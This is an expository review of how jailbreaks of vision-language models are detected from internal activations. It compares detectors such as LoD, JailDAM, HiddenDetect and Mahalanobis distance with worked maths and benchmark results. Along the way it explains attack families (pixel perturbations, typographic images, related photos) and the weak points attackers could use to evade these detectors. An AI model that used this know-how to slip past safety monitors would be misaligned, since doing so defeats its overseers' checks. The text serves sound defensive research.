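# Detecting Jailbreaks of Vision-Language Models from Internal Activations, and Testing the Detectors Against Adaptive Attack

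## Vision-language models, jailbreaks and activation-based detectors

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can give it a photograph, chart or screenshot with a question, and it replies in text. Developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make the model answer a request it was trained to refuse. The crafted part may be in the image, the text or both.

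Some defences try to detect jailbreaks from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A small program running alongside the model reads the activations and flags the input if they look abnormal or resemble those of harmful requests. Researchers report high detection rates for these activation-based detectors on collections of known attacks. An attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it is a harder test.

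### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding), passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It then appends one token and repeats. Images have no vocabulary, so the designer needs another way to turn them into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes three components that recur across designs: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

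LLaVA, an open model that many jailbreak papers use in their experiments, has about the simplest version of this design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, flattens the pixel values of each patch into a vector, and runs the vectors through its own layers so that each one includes information about the rest of the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. These are the wrong size for the language model, so LLaVA multiplies them by a projection matrix *W* to get *H* = *W* · *Z*, where *Z* holds the encoder's vectors and *H* holds vectors of the same dimension as word embeddings. The language model then receives *H* in the same sequence as the text, often in the middle of the instruction,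 as *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes. Image tokens and text tokens then pass through the same layers.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the matrix *W*, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained *W* and the language model together on conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images, with the encoder still frozen. None of the training data was aimed at safety, so LLaVA's tendency to refuse presumably comes from Vicuna, which learned it from text.

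Other designs change the connecting piece. Later versions of LLaVA replace the single matrix with a small neural network, and Flamingo feeds the image vectors into the language model through separate attention layers. The detectors discussed here mostly do not depend on this choice, because they read the activations that follow in the language model.

### What an activation is

An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one token. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) writes it as *x* with two indices, *i* for the token and *ℓ* for the layer. Papers also use the terms "hidden states", "representations" and "neuron activations", usually for the same thing.

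Suppose a model has 32 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 4,096 numbers. An input with 196 image tokens and 50 text tokens then produces 246 × 32 = 7,872 vectors in one pass, or about 32 million numbers. Detectors usually use only the vectors for the last input token, from one or more layers. In these language models a token can draw only on tokens that come before it, so only the last position can combine information from the whole image and the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from this position. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) compared using the last token alone with averaging over all tokens and with using the last five, and found that the last token alone gave the best detection.

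### Kinds of jailbreak input

*From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three broad forms of image-based attack.

In an optimised perturbation, the attacker uses an algorithm to adjust an image's pixel values until the model's behaviour changes. The changes can be too faint for a person to notice. Some of these attacks optimise directly for a harmful answer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes others that bring the image's embedding close to that of harmful content, so the accompanying text can be harmless.

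A cruder approach is to put the harmful request in the picture as words. The attacker types a bland prompt about the image, and the model reads the request from the image itself. Nearly every evaluation of detectors includes FigStep, a collection of such images.

The attacker can also pair a harmful request with a picture on the same subject, which makes a harmful answer more likely. The picture itself need not be unusual. Li and colleagues point out that signals that appear benign in isolation may cause harmful behaviour once the model combines them, which is a problem for any defence that inspects image and text separately.

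Text-only jailbreaks also work on vision-language models, which inherit the weaknesses of the language model they contain. These jailbreaks include role-play, conversations that escalate over several turns, and strings of tokens found by optimisation.

These inputs have little in common except their purpose. A faintly perturbed photograph, a picture of a sentence and a long role-play script could look abnormal in quite different ways, or not look abnormal at all. Papers on detecting jailbreaks also differ in what they count as an attack. A plainly worded harmful request is not a jailbreak if the model refuses it, yet many test collections include such requests among the inputs to detect. Gan and colleagues tested only on attacks that had succeeded against the model in question, while *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) included unsafe prompts from XSTest, a suite written to test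 where models refuse too much or too little.

### Why pixels give an attacker more room than words

Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, writes that adding a vision encoder "substantially expands the attack surface". This is partly because attackers gain a second input to exploit, but mainly because pixel values are continuous, or nearly so, while words are discrete.

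An attacker who wants to improve a text prompt has to replace one token with another. No token lies halfway between two others, so a small improvement may not exist, and the gradient, which gives the direction of improvement, points to a vector that matches no token. Pixels can be changed by very small amounts. The 224-by-224 image above holds 150,528 separate colour values, and the encoder, projection and language model that process them are all differentiable. Someone with access to the model's internals can therefore compute how a tiny change in every pixel would affect the answer, all at once. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) judged adversarial images to be orders of magnitude simpler to create than adversarial text for this reason. This advantage applies only to optimised perturbations. Attacks that use pictures of words or related photographs also go through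 the image input, but they don't rely on gradients or tiny pixel changes.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An activation-based detector computes a single number, the score *s*(*x*), from the activations for an input *x*, and flags the input when *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold θ. The threshold sets the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Nearly all the design effort goes into the score. Some detectors measure how far an input lies from normal ones, and others also use harmful examples or the model's signs of refusal.

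Suppose a test set contains 200 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, and the detector gives these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 180 / 200 = 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, here 50 / 1,000 = 5%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. A detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

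AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows detectors to be compared without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three benign inputs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

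Detectors that catch similar shares of attacks can differ widely in how many benign inputs they flag. In the LLaVA experiments of *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, one detector flagged 97.2% of attacks on average, and a simple clustering baseline flagged 97.4%. The baseline also flagged 72.9% of benign inputs, and its AUROC was 0.598. The better detector had an AUROC of 0.986 but still flagged 15.2% of benign inputs at its chosen threshold. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce those false alarms, but cannot tell from AUROC alone how many attacks would then get through. Some papers therefore report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate instead, which Gan and colleagues cap at 5%.

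### Other ways to detect a jailbreak

Detectors differ in what they read, and this largely determines when they can act and what they cost.

Input filters examine the prompt and image without using the protected model's internals. A perplexity filter flags text that a language model rates as very improbable, so it works well against optimised strings of gibberish but poorly against a fluent role-play script. CIDER compares embeddings of the image and the text. Some operators have a second language model read the input, which takes more memory and adds delay.

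Other checks run the protected model several times. JailGuard perturbs the input, collects the model's responses to the variants and flags the input if the responses diverge, on the theory that jailbreaks are fragile. But responses are consistent both when an attack works on every variant and when the model refuses every variant, so low divergence does not distinguish a successful attack from a failed one.

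GradSafe is the standard example of a gradient-based check. Like activation-based detectors, it needs access to the model's internals, but it uses gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. It looks for a characteristic pattern in the gradients of the parameters that matter most for safety. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model in addition to the usual forward pass.

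Output classifiers check the model's answer for harm directly, whatever jailbreak produced it. They can't do this until the model has produced some output, but streaming versions check the answer as it is generated and can stop the model partway.

Surveys and papers classify detectors differently. In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) group consistency checks and gradient checks as defences at the "perception layer", separate from the review of outputs. Jiang and colleagues class both GradSafe and perplexity filters as "uncertainty-based". When a paper claims to beat "existing detectors", it is worth checking which ones it ran.

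### Why activations looked promising

The activations at the last input token are available before generation starts, so a detector that reads them can block the request before any harmful text appears and save the compute needed to generate it.

Reading internal activations also takes little extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* measured 0.638 seconds for one forward pass of LLaVA, to which its two detectors added 0.026 and 0.036 seconds, or about 4.0% and 5.5%. On FigStep inputs to LLaVA, Gan and colleagues timed their own detector at 1.02 seconds per input, CIDER at 5.42 and JailGuard at 84.27. The model took 12.08 seconds to answer with no detector. These are developers' timings of their own methods against rivals, but the roughly eighty-fold gap with JailGuard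 would still be large after allowing for some favouritism. The saving requires access to the model's internals, which a company serving its own model has but a customer using the model through an interface usually does not.

The strongest reason for optimism was that benign and harmful inputs are easy to separate. Gan and colleagues tested four vision-language models on three collections of attacks and three of benign inputs. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish one attack collection from one benign collection. The classifiers at nearly every layer were close to 100% accurate on new examples from the same two collections.

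In the same experiment, no single layer's classifier worked well across the other collections. On Janus-pro, one of the four models, the worst-case accuracy of every layer fell below 80%. Two collections can differ in topic, layout and image style as well as in harmfulness, and a classifier can use any of these differences. One way to control for this is to compare prompts that are almost identical except that one of them is harmful. Representational Contrastive Scoring used such prompts to choose which layers to read, and found the clearest separation in the middle layers. So activations probably carry some information about harm itself, but a high accuracy figure doesn't show how much a given detector relies on that information rather than on incidental features of the test data.

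### Static and adaptive testing

Almost all the figures above come from static evaluation, in which researchers assemble a fixed set of attacks, made without regard to the detector, and count how many it flags. Static tests can still be demanding. Representational Contrastive Scoring, for example, was trained on two families of attack from a large benchmark and tested on a third that was absent from training. That test is static because the third family was designed to get past the model, not the detector. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. The attacker must draw out the harmful answer while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. How hard this is depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can access and may change, and what resources they have. Activations are functions of the pixels, so the freedom to vary an image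 continuously, which helps an attacker against the model, may also help against the detector. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that some adversarial inputs may evade their method by exploiting "subtle decision boundaries in the model's latent space", but static tests don't measure how well an attacker could do this deliberately.

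## Detectors that flag departures from normal inputs

An anomaly detector models benign inputs and flags whatever departs from them. Its main advantage is that developers can build it without examples of jailbreaks. Attackers keep inventing new methods, and a classifier trained on known ones may miss the next, but benign questions about images are easy to collect in large numbers. The approach works if attacks look unusual in the features the detector uses and most benign inputs don't.

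### Building an anomaly detector

The developer starts with a set of benign inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and turns each into a feature vector *z*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ). In an activation-based detector, *f* usually returns the last input token's activation at a chosen layer, which for LLaVA is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The developer then fits a statistical model to these *n* vectors. For a new input *x*, the detector computes *z* = *f*(*x*) and scores how badly *z* fits the statistical model.

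The threshold can come from benign inputs too. If the developer scores a fresh batch of benign inputs and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, the detector will flag about 5% of benign inputs in use, provided that users send the same kind of input as the batch contained.

### Mahalanobis distance

The obvious score is the ordinary distance between *z* and the average benign vector. It works poorly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be routine in one direction and extraordinary in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. The developer estimates the mean *μ* of the benign vectors and their covariance matrix *C*:

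*μ* = (1/*n*) ∑ *z*ᵢ

*C* = (1/(*n* − 1)) ∑ (*z*ᵢ − *μ*)(*z*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ

The diagonal of *C* holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. The score is

*D*(*z*) = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)].

Take a two-dimensional case with mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Inverting *C* turns the variances into weights of 1/4 and 4, so the Mahalanobis distances are

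- for (2, 0): √(2² × 1/4) = 1
- for (0, 2): √(2² × 4) = 4

The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag only (0, 2).

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations. If both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.03 and the point (1, −1) about 4.47. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is normal on its own, but benign inputs almost never combine them that way. This could help detect jailbreaks whose image and text each look harmless, if the combination shows up in the activations.

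When benign vectors follow a normal distribution, the negative logarithm of their probability density equals ½*D*² plus a constant, where *D* is the Mahalanobis distance. Ranking inputs by *D* therefore also ranks them by how improbable they would be as benign inputs.

Estimating *C* is hard in practice. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, *C* has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a developer may have only a few hundred benign examples. With 414 examples, the sample covariance has zero variance in at least 3,683 directions and *C*⁻¹ does not exist. The usual remedy is to regularise the estimate. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* gives the formula for one common method, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

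*Ĉ* = (1 − *λ*) *C* + *λ* (tr(*C*)/*d*) *I*

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and tr(*C*)/*d* is the average variance. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, *λ* = 0.1 changes the variances to about 3.81 and 0.44, and the distance of (0, 2) falls from 4 to about 3.02. The thousands of directions in which the training examples did not vary now all have the same small variance, so a new input that moves in any of them can get a high score, whatever the reason for the movement.

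### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance from a single mean assumes that benign inputs form one cluster. Suppose instead that half are photographs clustered around (−5, 0) and half are charts clustered around (5, 0). The mean is (0, 0), where there are no benign inputs, yet an input there gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

A *k*-nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by storing the benign vectors and measuring the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest:

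*s*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

The input at (0, 0) would now score about 5, and an input inside either cluster would score close to zero. With *k* = 1, one odd example in the benign set can make everything near it look normal. A larger *k* reduces this problem but raises the scores of inputs in small benign clusters. Developers often scale the vectors to length 1 first so that the score depends only on direction. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the benign distribution. However, in thousands of dimensions, distances between points become less informative and a small reference set leaves most of the space empty.

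### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a vector to fewer numbers and then tries to restore the original. The developer trains the encoder and decoder together on benign vectors only, to minimise the squared difference between input and output. The anomaly score of a new input is the same quantity:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*z* − dec(enc(*z*))‖²

The compressed vector is too small to encode arbitrary inputs, so the network has to rely on regularities in the benign data. For example, if benign points all lie on the line where both coordinates are equal, a linear autoencoder needs only one number per point. It restores (3, 3) exactly but maps (3, −3) to (0, 0), for a squared error of 3² + 3² = 18.

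The same autoencoder also reconstructs (30, 30) exactly, although that point may be ten times further out than anything in the training data. A low reconstruction error therefore shows only that an input fits the patterns the network learned, not that it resembles the benign examples.

### Learning to Detect: from activations to layer-by-layer scores

All three scores treat every feature as potentially relevant, but most of what an activation encodes has nothing to do with safety. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the irrelevant information before looking for anomalies. Their detector, Learning to Detect (LoD), has two stages.

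At each layer *ℓ*, they train a linear classifier to distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones. An unsafe input here is a plain harmful request with a matching picture, before anyone has applied a jailbreak method to it. The classifier outputs

*p*ℓ = sigmoid(*w*ℓ · *e*ℓ + *b*ℓ),

where *e*ℓ is the layer's activation and *p*ℓ is the estimated probability that the input is unsafe. They keep the layers whose classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples and string the probabilities together. The last token's activations across all layers, more than 100,000 numbers in each of the models tested, are now reduced to a few dozen at most, one per retained layer.

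They then fit an autoencoder to these vectors, using only safe inputs. Suppose a model has three retained layers and safe inputs score around (0.05, 0.02, 0.01). If a jailbreak scores (0.60, 0.40, 0.30) and the autoencoder outputs the usual safe scores, the squared error is 0.55² + 0.38² + 0.29² ≈ 0.53. A safe input would give an error close to zero. The autoencoder can also detect unusual relationships between layers, which a separate limit on each *p*ℓ would miss.

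LoD is an anomaly detector with some supervision, since its first stage needs harmful requests, but no stage trains on jailbreaks. A jailbreak built to change the model's output should still leave traces of the harmful request in earlier layers, and Liang and colleagues found that on average it does. In their plots of the layer-by-layer probabilities, attacked inputs generally fell between safe and unsafe ones, clearly above the safe curve.

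The training sets were small. The classifiers used 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, with another 100 pairs for validation. The safe text came from GQA, a collection of questions about scenes, and the unsafe text came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. A text-to-image model generated the pictures for both. The autoencoder trained on 320 safe inputs, with 80 kept for validation. Fitting the two stages took 12 seconds and 2 seconds.

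For testing, Liang and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful questions with related images, and applied four jailbreak methods to them. A fifth method, HADES, came with its own dataset. Two of the methods optimise pixels by gradient, and the other three mainly manipulate the prompt or how the image is constructed. The benign test inputs were 400 questions from SEED-Bench, a general benchmark for vision-language models. A supplementary test instead used 400 from MM-Vet2, another general benchmark.

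| Model | Average AUROC, SEED-Bench | Lowest for any attack | Average AUROC, MM-Vet2 | Lowest for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9798 | 0.9636 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9820 | 0.9355 |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9677 | 0.8912 |

With SEED-Bench as the benign set, LoD also detected at least 99.9% of attacks on average at a false positive rate of 1%. All the competing detectors performed much worse overall. HiddenDetect averaged an AUROC of 0.8665 on LLaVA but fell to 0.4527 on one attack.

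The MM-Vet2 results are a better guide to what LoD can do than the 0.9999 result. The two tests used the same attacks and detector, and differed only in their benign inputs. On LLaVA, the average reconstruction error was 0.0095 for SEED-Bench and 0.1074 for MM-Vet2, about eleven times as high. One of the five attacks produced inputs with errors between 0.4426 and 0.5363, all below the highest MM-Vet2 error of 0.7465.

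AUROC doesn't show whether a detector's threshold will work in practice. Liang and colleagues propose setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores on a third benign collection, MOAT, which gives 0.075 for LLaVA. On all three models, the average MM-Vet2 score is above that model's threshold. A few very high scores may be pulling the average up, so this doesn't show that most MM-Vet2 inputs would be flagged, but the false positive rate on them is probably well above the 10% that the percentile might suggest.

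Liang and colleagues also tested LoD with parts removed. When they dropped the autoencoder and flagged any input whose score exceeded a limit at any layer, the average AUROC fell to between 0.710 and 0.879, depending on the model. When they dropped the classifiers and fed raw activations from all layers to the autoencoder, the average fell to between 0.151 and 0.483. This is worse than chance, meaning the autoencoder tended to score the jailbreaks as more normal than the benign test questions. A plausible reason is that raw activations mostly reflect topic, wording and image style, and that the SEED-Bench questions differed more from the training data in those respects than the jailbreaks did.

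Most of LoD's detection performance therefore comes from its classifiers, so it matters what they have learned. A plane can almost always separate 200 points in a 4,096-dimensional space, so good accuracy on the training pairs would not show this. Accuracy on held-out pairs is more informative, and it exceeded 90% from the fourth layer on. Liang and colleagues say the tenth layer is typical for text-only models, and suggest that visual information makes the safety concept emerge earlier. But the held-out pairs came from the same two collections as the training pairs. A question about what is in a scene differs from a request for harmful help in form and subject as well as in safety, and early layers are well placed to pick up form and subject. Gan and colleagues also found that near-perfect classifiers failed on other collections, which is a reason for caution. LoD's good results on SEED-Bench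 and MM-Vet2 show that its classifiers transfer beyond the two collections, at least to other general questions about images.

### JailDAM: anomaly detection without the model's activations

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is an anomaly detector that needs no access to the protected model's internals. It takes its features from CLIP, which embeds both images and text, so it is not an activation-based detector in the sense used here. Its features for a given input are the same whether the protected model is LLaVA or a proprietary system.

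The detector compares each input with a memory bank of unsafe concepts. To build the bank, Nian and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of harmful-content policies and asked it for short phrases describing each category's important features, the broader classes it belongs to, and the contexts where it commonly appears. For privacy violations, the phrases included "personal data" and "phishing attempts". CLIP then turns the phrases into vectors.

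For an input with CLIP embedding *E*(*x*) and a matrix *P* of concept vectors, JailDAM computes

*Z* = softmax(*E*(*x*) · *P*ᵀ / √*d*),

once for the text and once for the image, and joins the results. Each entry of *Z* measures how strongly the input aligns with one unsafe concept relative to the others. An autoencoder trained only on safe inputs reconstructs *Z*, and its squared error is the score.

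Because the softmax outputs always sum to 1, even a photograph of a garden has its full weight spread over a list of unsafe concepts. The autoencoder learns how that weight is typically distributed for safe inputs. A jailbreak may produce an unusual distribution by concentrating the weight on one dangerous concept, but a harmless input from an unfamiliar field may produce one too.

JailDAM also updates its memory bank during use, with the aim of keeping up with new attacks without retraining. If an input has little similarity to anything in the bank, the detector replaces the least-used concept with a vector representing the part of the input that the bank did not capture. An input's score can therefore depend on which inputs came before it, so results may vary with the order of a test set. Unfamiliar inputs are also not necessarily unsafe, so the updates may add harmless concepts to a bank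 meant for unsafe ones.

Nian and colleagues designed the method to detect jailbreaks that hide a harmful request in the visible structure of an image, such as pictures of written text. They left faint pixel perturbations to other defences, such as adversarial training.

### How far simple distances go

JailDAM has a concept bank, two sets of attention features, an autoencoder and a memory that updates itself. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compares JailDAM with the two simplest scores above, using JailDAM's own test setup. The benign data came from MM-Vet-v2, with 80% of its inputs (414) used for training and the rest for testing. The attacks came from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K, a large collection of jailbreaks. The simple detectors were trained without harmful examples.

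The experimenters computed each score on two kinds of features. The first was LLaVA's activations at layer 16, near the middle of the model. The second was embeddings from FLAVA, a general-purpose model of images and text unrelated to LLaVA.

| Detector | Features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA, layer 16 | 99.36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 97.70% |
| 3 nearest neighbours | LLaVA, layer 16 | 96.38% |
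| JailDAM | CLIP | 95.50% |
| 3 nearest neighbours | FLAVA | 88.67% |
| GradSafe | LLaVA gradients | 85.13% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA activations | 80.50% |

A formula from the 1930s, applied to one layer, outperformed every purpose-built detector in the comparison. Its lead over JailDAM may be slightly larger than it looks. JailDAM's AUROC was 91.26%, 96.08% and 94.65% on the separate attack collections. Weighting these by the proportions inferred from most of the other rows gives an overall figure of about 93%.

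Mahalanobis distance on FLAVA embeddings reached 97.70%, even though FLAVA has no access to LLaVA's safety training or to how LLaVA processes the input. This is a reason for caution in reading the LLaVA result as evidence that its activations contain an unusually clear signal of harm. The benign training and test inputs all came from one benchmark, MM-Vet-v2, and the attacks all came from elsewhere, so a detector could do very well just by recognising inputs from that benchmark.

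In LoD's experiment on raw activations, the benign training and test data came from different sources, and an autoencoder did worse than chance. The contrast with that experiment also suggests that the choice of benign data affects detection. The two experiments use different layers and anomaly scores, so they don't isolate this effect. Still, a result of 99% on familiar benign inputs is weak evidence of how well a detector will handle unfamiliar ones.

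The benign test set was also small. It was 20% of MM-Vet-v2, or about 100 inputs, so each benign input wrongly flagged raises the false positive rate by about one percentage point.

### When harmless inputs are new

An anomaly score measures how far an input is from the benign examples, so unusual inputs can score high even when they are harmless. These could include a radiologist's question about a scan, a photograph of a handwritten recipe in a language missing from the training set, or an unusually long prompt.

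*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tests this directly on JailDAM by adding benign inputs from domains absent from the detector's training data, including questions about medical images from VQA-RAD.

| Benign test data | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 0.9126 | 0.9491 | 0.9762 |
| With unseen benign domains | 0.7057 | 0.5692 | 0.9452 |

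(The 0.9126 matches JailDAM's result on MM-SafetyBench alone, which is why it is lower than the 95.50% in the earlier comparison.)

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. In the original setup, about 5 in every 100 flagged inputs were benign, compared with about 43 with the new domains. Recall, or the true positive rate, barely changed, so performance fell almost entirely because of false alarms. Precision also depends on the ratio of attacks to benign inputs, so adding benign inputs can lower it even when the false positive rate stays the same. AUROC doesn't depend on this ratio, and its fall of 0.21 shows that JailDAM became much worse at ranking attacks above benign inputs.

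Results were similar on the same paper's main benchmark, which uses different benign collections for training and testing and mixes text-only inputs with images. JailDAM's AUROC there was 0.789, and it caught 70.6% of attacks while flagging 27.1% of benign inputs. FLAVA embeddings, which were very effective in the easier setup, gave an AUROC of only 0.617 with logistic regression, even though the classifier's training data included harmful examples.

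These tests measured JailDAM. Mahalanobis distance on activations might perform better or worse under the same change, but has no obvious protection against it. A medical image that moves the activations in a direction the 414 training examples don't cover would increase the distance just as an attack would.

The developer can collect benign inputs from more domains, which reduces false alarms in those domains. But a model of "normal" broad enough to cover medical scans, screenshots, several languages and long role-play stories will also cover some jailbreaks. A harmful request paired with an ordinary related photograph may already resemble the benign examples in everything except its purpose. The problem is smaller for a narrow service, such as one that only reads receipts, because the operator may be happy to reject anything else.

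LoD deals with the problem by discarding most of the information in the activations before it looks for anomalies. A new image style should then matter only if it changes the classifiers' estimates of harm. LoD's AUROC fell by about 0.02 to 0.03 when the benign data changed, far less than JailDAM's. However, MM-Vet2 is a milder change than a set of medical images, and the jump in benign scores shows that some novelty still gets through LoD's filter. A detector can also compare each input with known harmful examples as well as benign ones, so that distance from the benign set alone doesn't make an input look like an attack.

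## Detectors that use harmful examples or the model's refusal signal

Raising JailDAM's threshold to prevent false alarms on unfamiliar inputs would also have made it miss attacks. In the tests from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, the average reconstruction error was 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for harmless medical questions, so a threshold low enough to catch a typical attack would also flag a typical medical question.

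A developer can instead give the detector information about harm, and must then choose which activations to read and what to compare them with. HiddenDetect, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) and JDJN (Gan et al.) differ in these choices.

| Detector | Activations it reads | What it compares them with | Harmful examples it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Last token, middle to late layers | Words typical of refusals | A small set of harmful prompts |
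| RCS | Last token, one middle layer | Known benign and known harmful inputs | 1,000 in the main experiment |
| JDJN | Selected neurons in layers spread through the model | A boundary learned from benign inputs and jailbreaks | A few hundred successful jailbreaks |

### HiddenDetect: similarity to refusal words

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its final activation by an "unembedding" matrix, which produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. A larger number means a more probable token. Applying the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer roughly shows which tokens that activation makes more probable. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.

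To build a list of refusal words, Jiang and colleagues gave the model harmful prompts with images and collected the most frequent refusal words in its answers, such as "sorry". They then applied the unembedding matrix to the last token's activation at every layer, looked at the five highest-scoring tokens, and added any new refusal-related ones to the list. They repeated this until few new words appeared.

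The final list has 20 entries. Some, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", are typical of refusals, but others, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", relate to danger. A harmless question about crime might therefore raise the score even when the model has no tendency to refuse it.

The refusal vector *r* has one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others. If *v*ℓ is the vector of token scores at layer *ℓ*, the refusal signal at that layer is the cosine similarity

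*F*ℓ = (*v*ℓ · *r*) / (‖*v*ℓ‖ ‖*r*‖).

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "the", "sure", "cat", "sorry" and "harmful", so that *r* = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). An activation with token scores (1, 0, 1, 3, 2) has a similarity to *r* of 5 / (√15 × √2) ≈ 0.91. One with scores (3, 4, 2, 0, 1) has a similarity of 1 / (√30 × √2) ≈ 0.13.

Twelve prompts, six safe and six unsafe, determine which layers to use. Jiang and colleagues averaged *F*ℓ over each group and subtracted the safe average from the unsafe one. The chosen range runs from the first layer where this difference exceeds its value at the final layer to the last such layer. For LLaVA, it covers layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under the refusal signal across the range, which the trapezoidal rule approximates:

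*s*(*x*) = ∑ (*F*ℓ + *F*ℓ₊₁) / 2, for *ℓ* from 16 to 28.

The choice of layers has a large effect. With FigStep images as attacks and MM-Vet as the benign set, AUROC was 0.830 for the chosen layers, 0.640 for all layers and 0.502 for all layers except the chosen ones. This comparison used a simple sum instead of the trapezoidal rule. Even the final layer was unreliable, because many harmful inputs had a weaker refusal signal there than benign ones.

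Jiang and colleagues also multiplied the weights in LLaVA's layers 16 to 29 by 1.1, and the model's refusals of harmless questions containing alarming words rose from 33 to 47. This is better evidence that the layers contribute to refusal than the separation of scores is, because changing the layers changed the model's behaviour.

### Why the refusal signal can arrive late

Jiang and colleagues plotted the refusal signal across layers for different versions of harmful requests. Direct requests produced a strong signal, with or without a related picture. Jailbreak versions produced a weaker signal that peaked in later layers, and adding a generated image delayed the peak further. Attacks with later peaks tended to succeed more often. They propose that combining an image with text, like wording a request indirectly, requires extra processing before the model can represent the request plainly.

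The plots cover only a few kinds of query, so the link between delay and success is tentative. The delay does not necessarily contradict Liang and colleagues' suggestion that visual information makes the safety concept emerge earlier, because the two groups measured different things. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to pick up any difference between safe and unsafe inputs, whereas HiddenDetect measures similarity to a list of words. Activations could encode a harmful subject in early layers and begin to resemble a refusal only in later ones. Gan and colleagues point out that the logit lens is noisy in early layers, so some of the apparent delay may come from the measurement.

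The weaker signal is a bigger problem for HiddenDetect than the delay, because the detector relies on traces of refusal, which the attack was designed to suppress.

This may explain why HiddenDetect's results vary so much between tests. In its developers' experiments on LLaVA, it averaged an AUROC of 0.922 over four test collections, compared with 0.798 for GradSafe, the next-best method in their main comparison. It averaged 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. On the mixed benchmark used to test RCS, its AUROC on LLaVA was 0.901, close to the original result.

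Gan and colleagues found much lower detection rates. With the false positive rate capped at 5%, HiddenDetect caught 33.5% of JailbreakV-28K attacks, 55.2% of FigStep attacks and 34.0% of attacks from JAMLLM, which optimises an image by gradient. Part of the gap comes from using a strict threshold instead of AUROC. The test also included only successful attacks, so it left out the harmful inputs the model refuses, which should be the easiest for HiddenDetect to catch and the least important to block.

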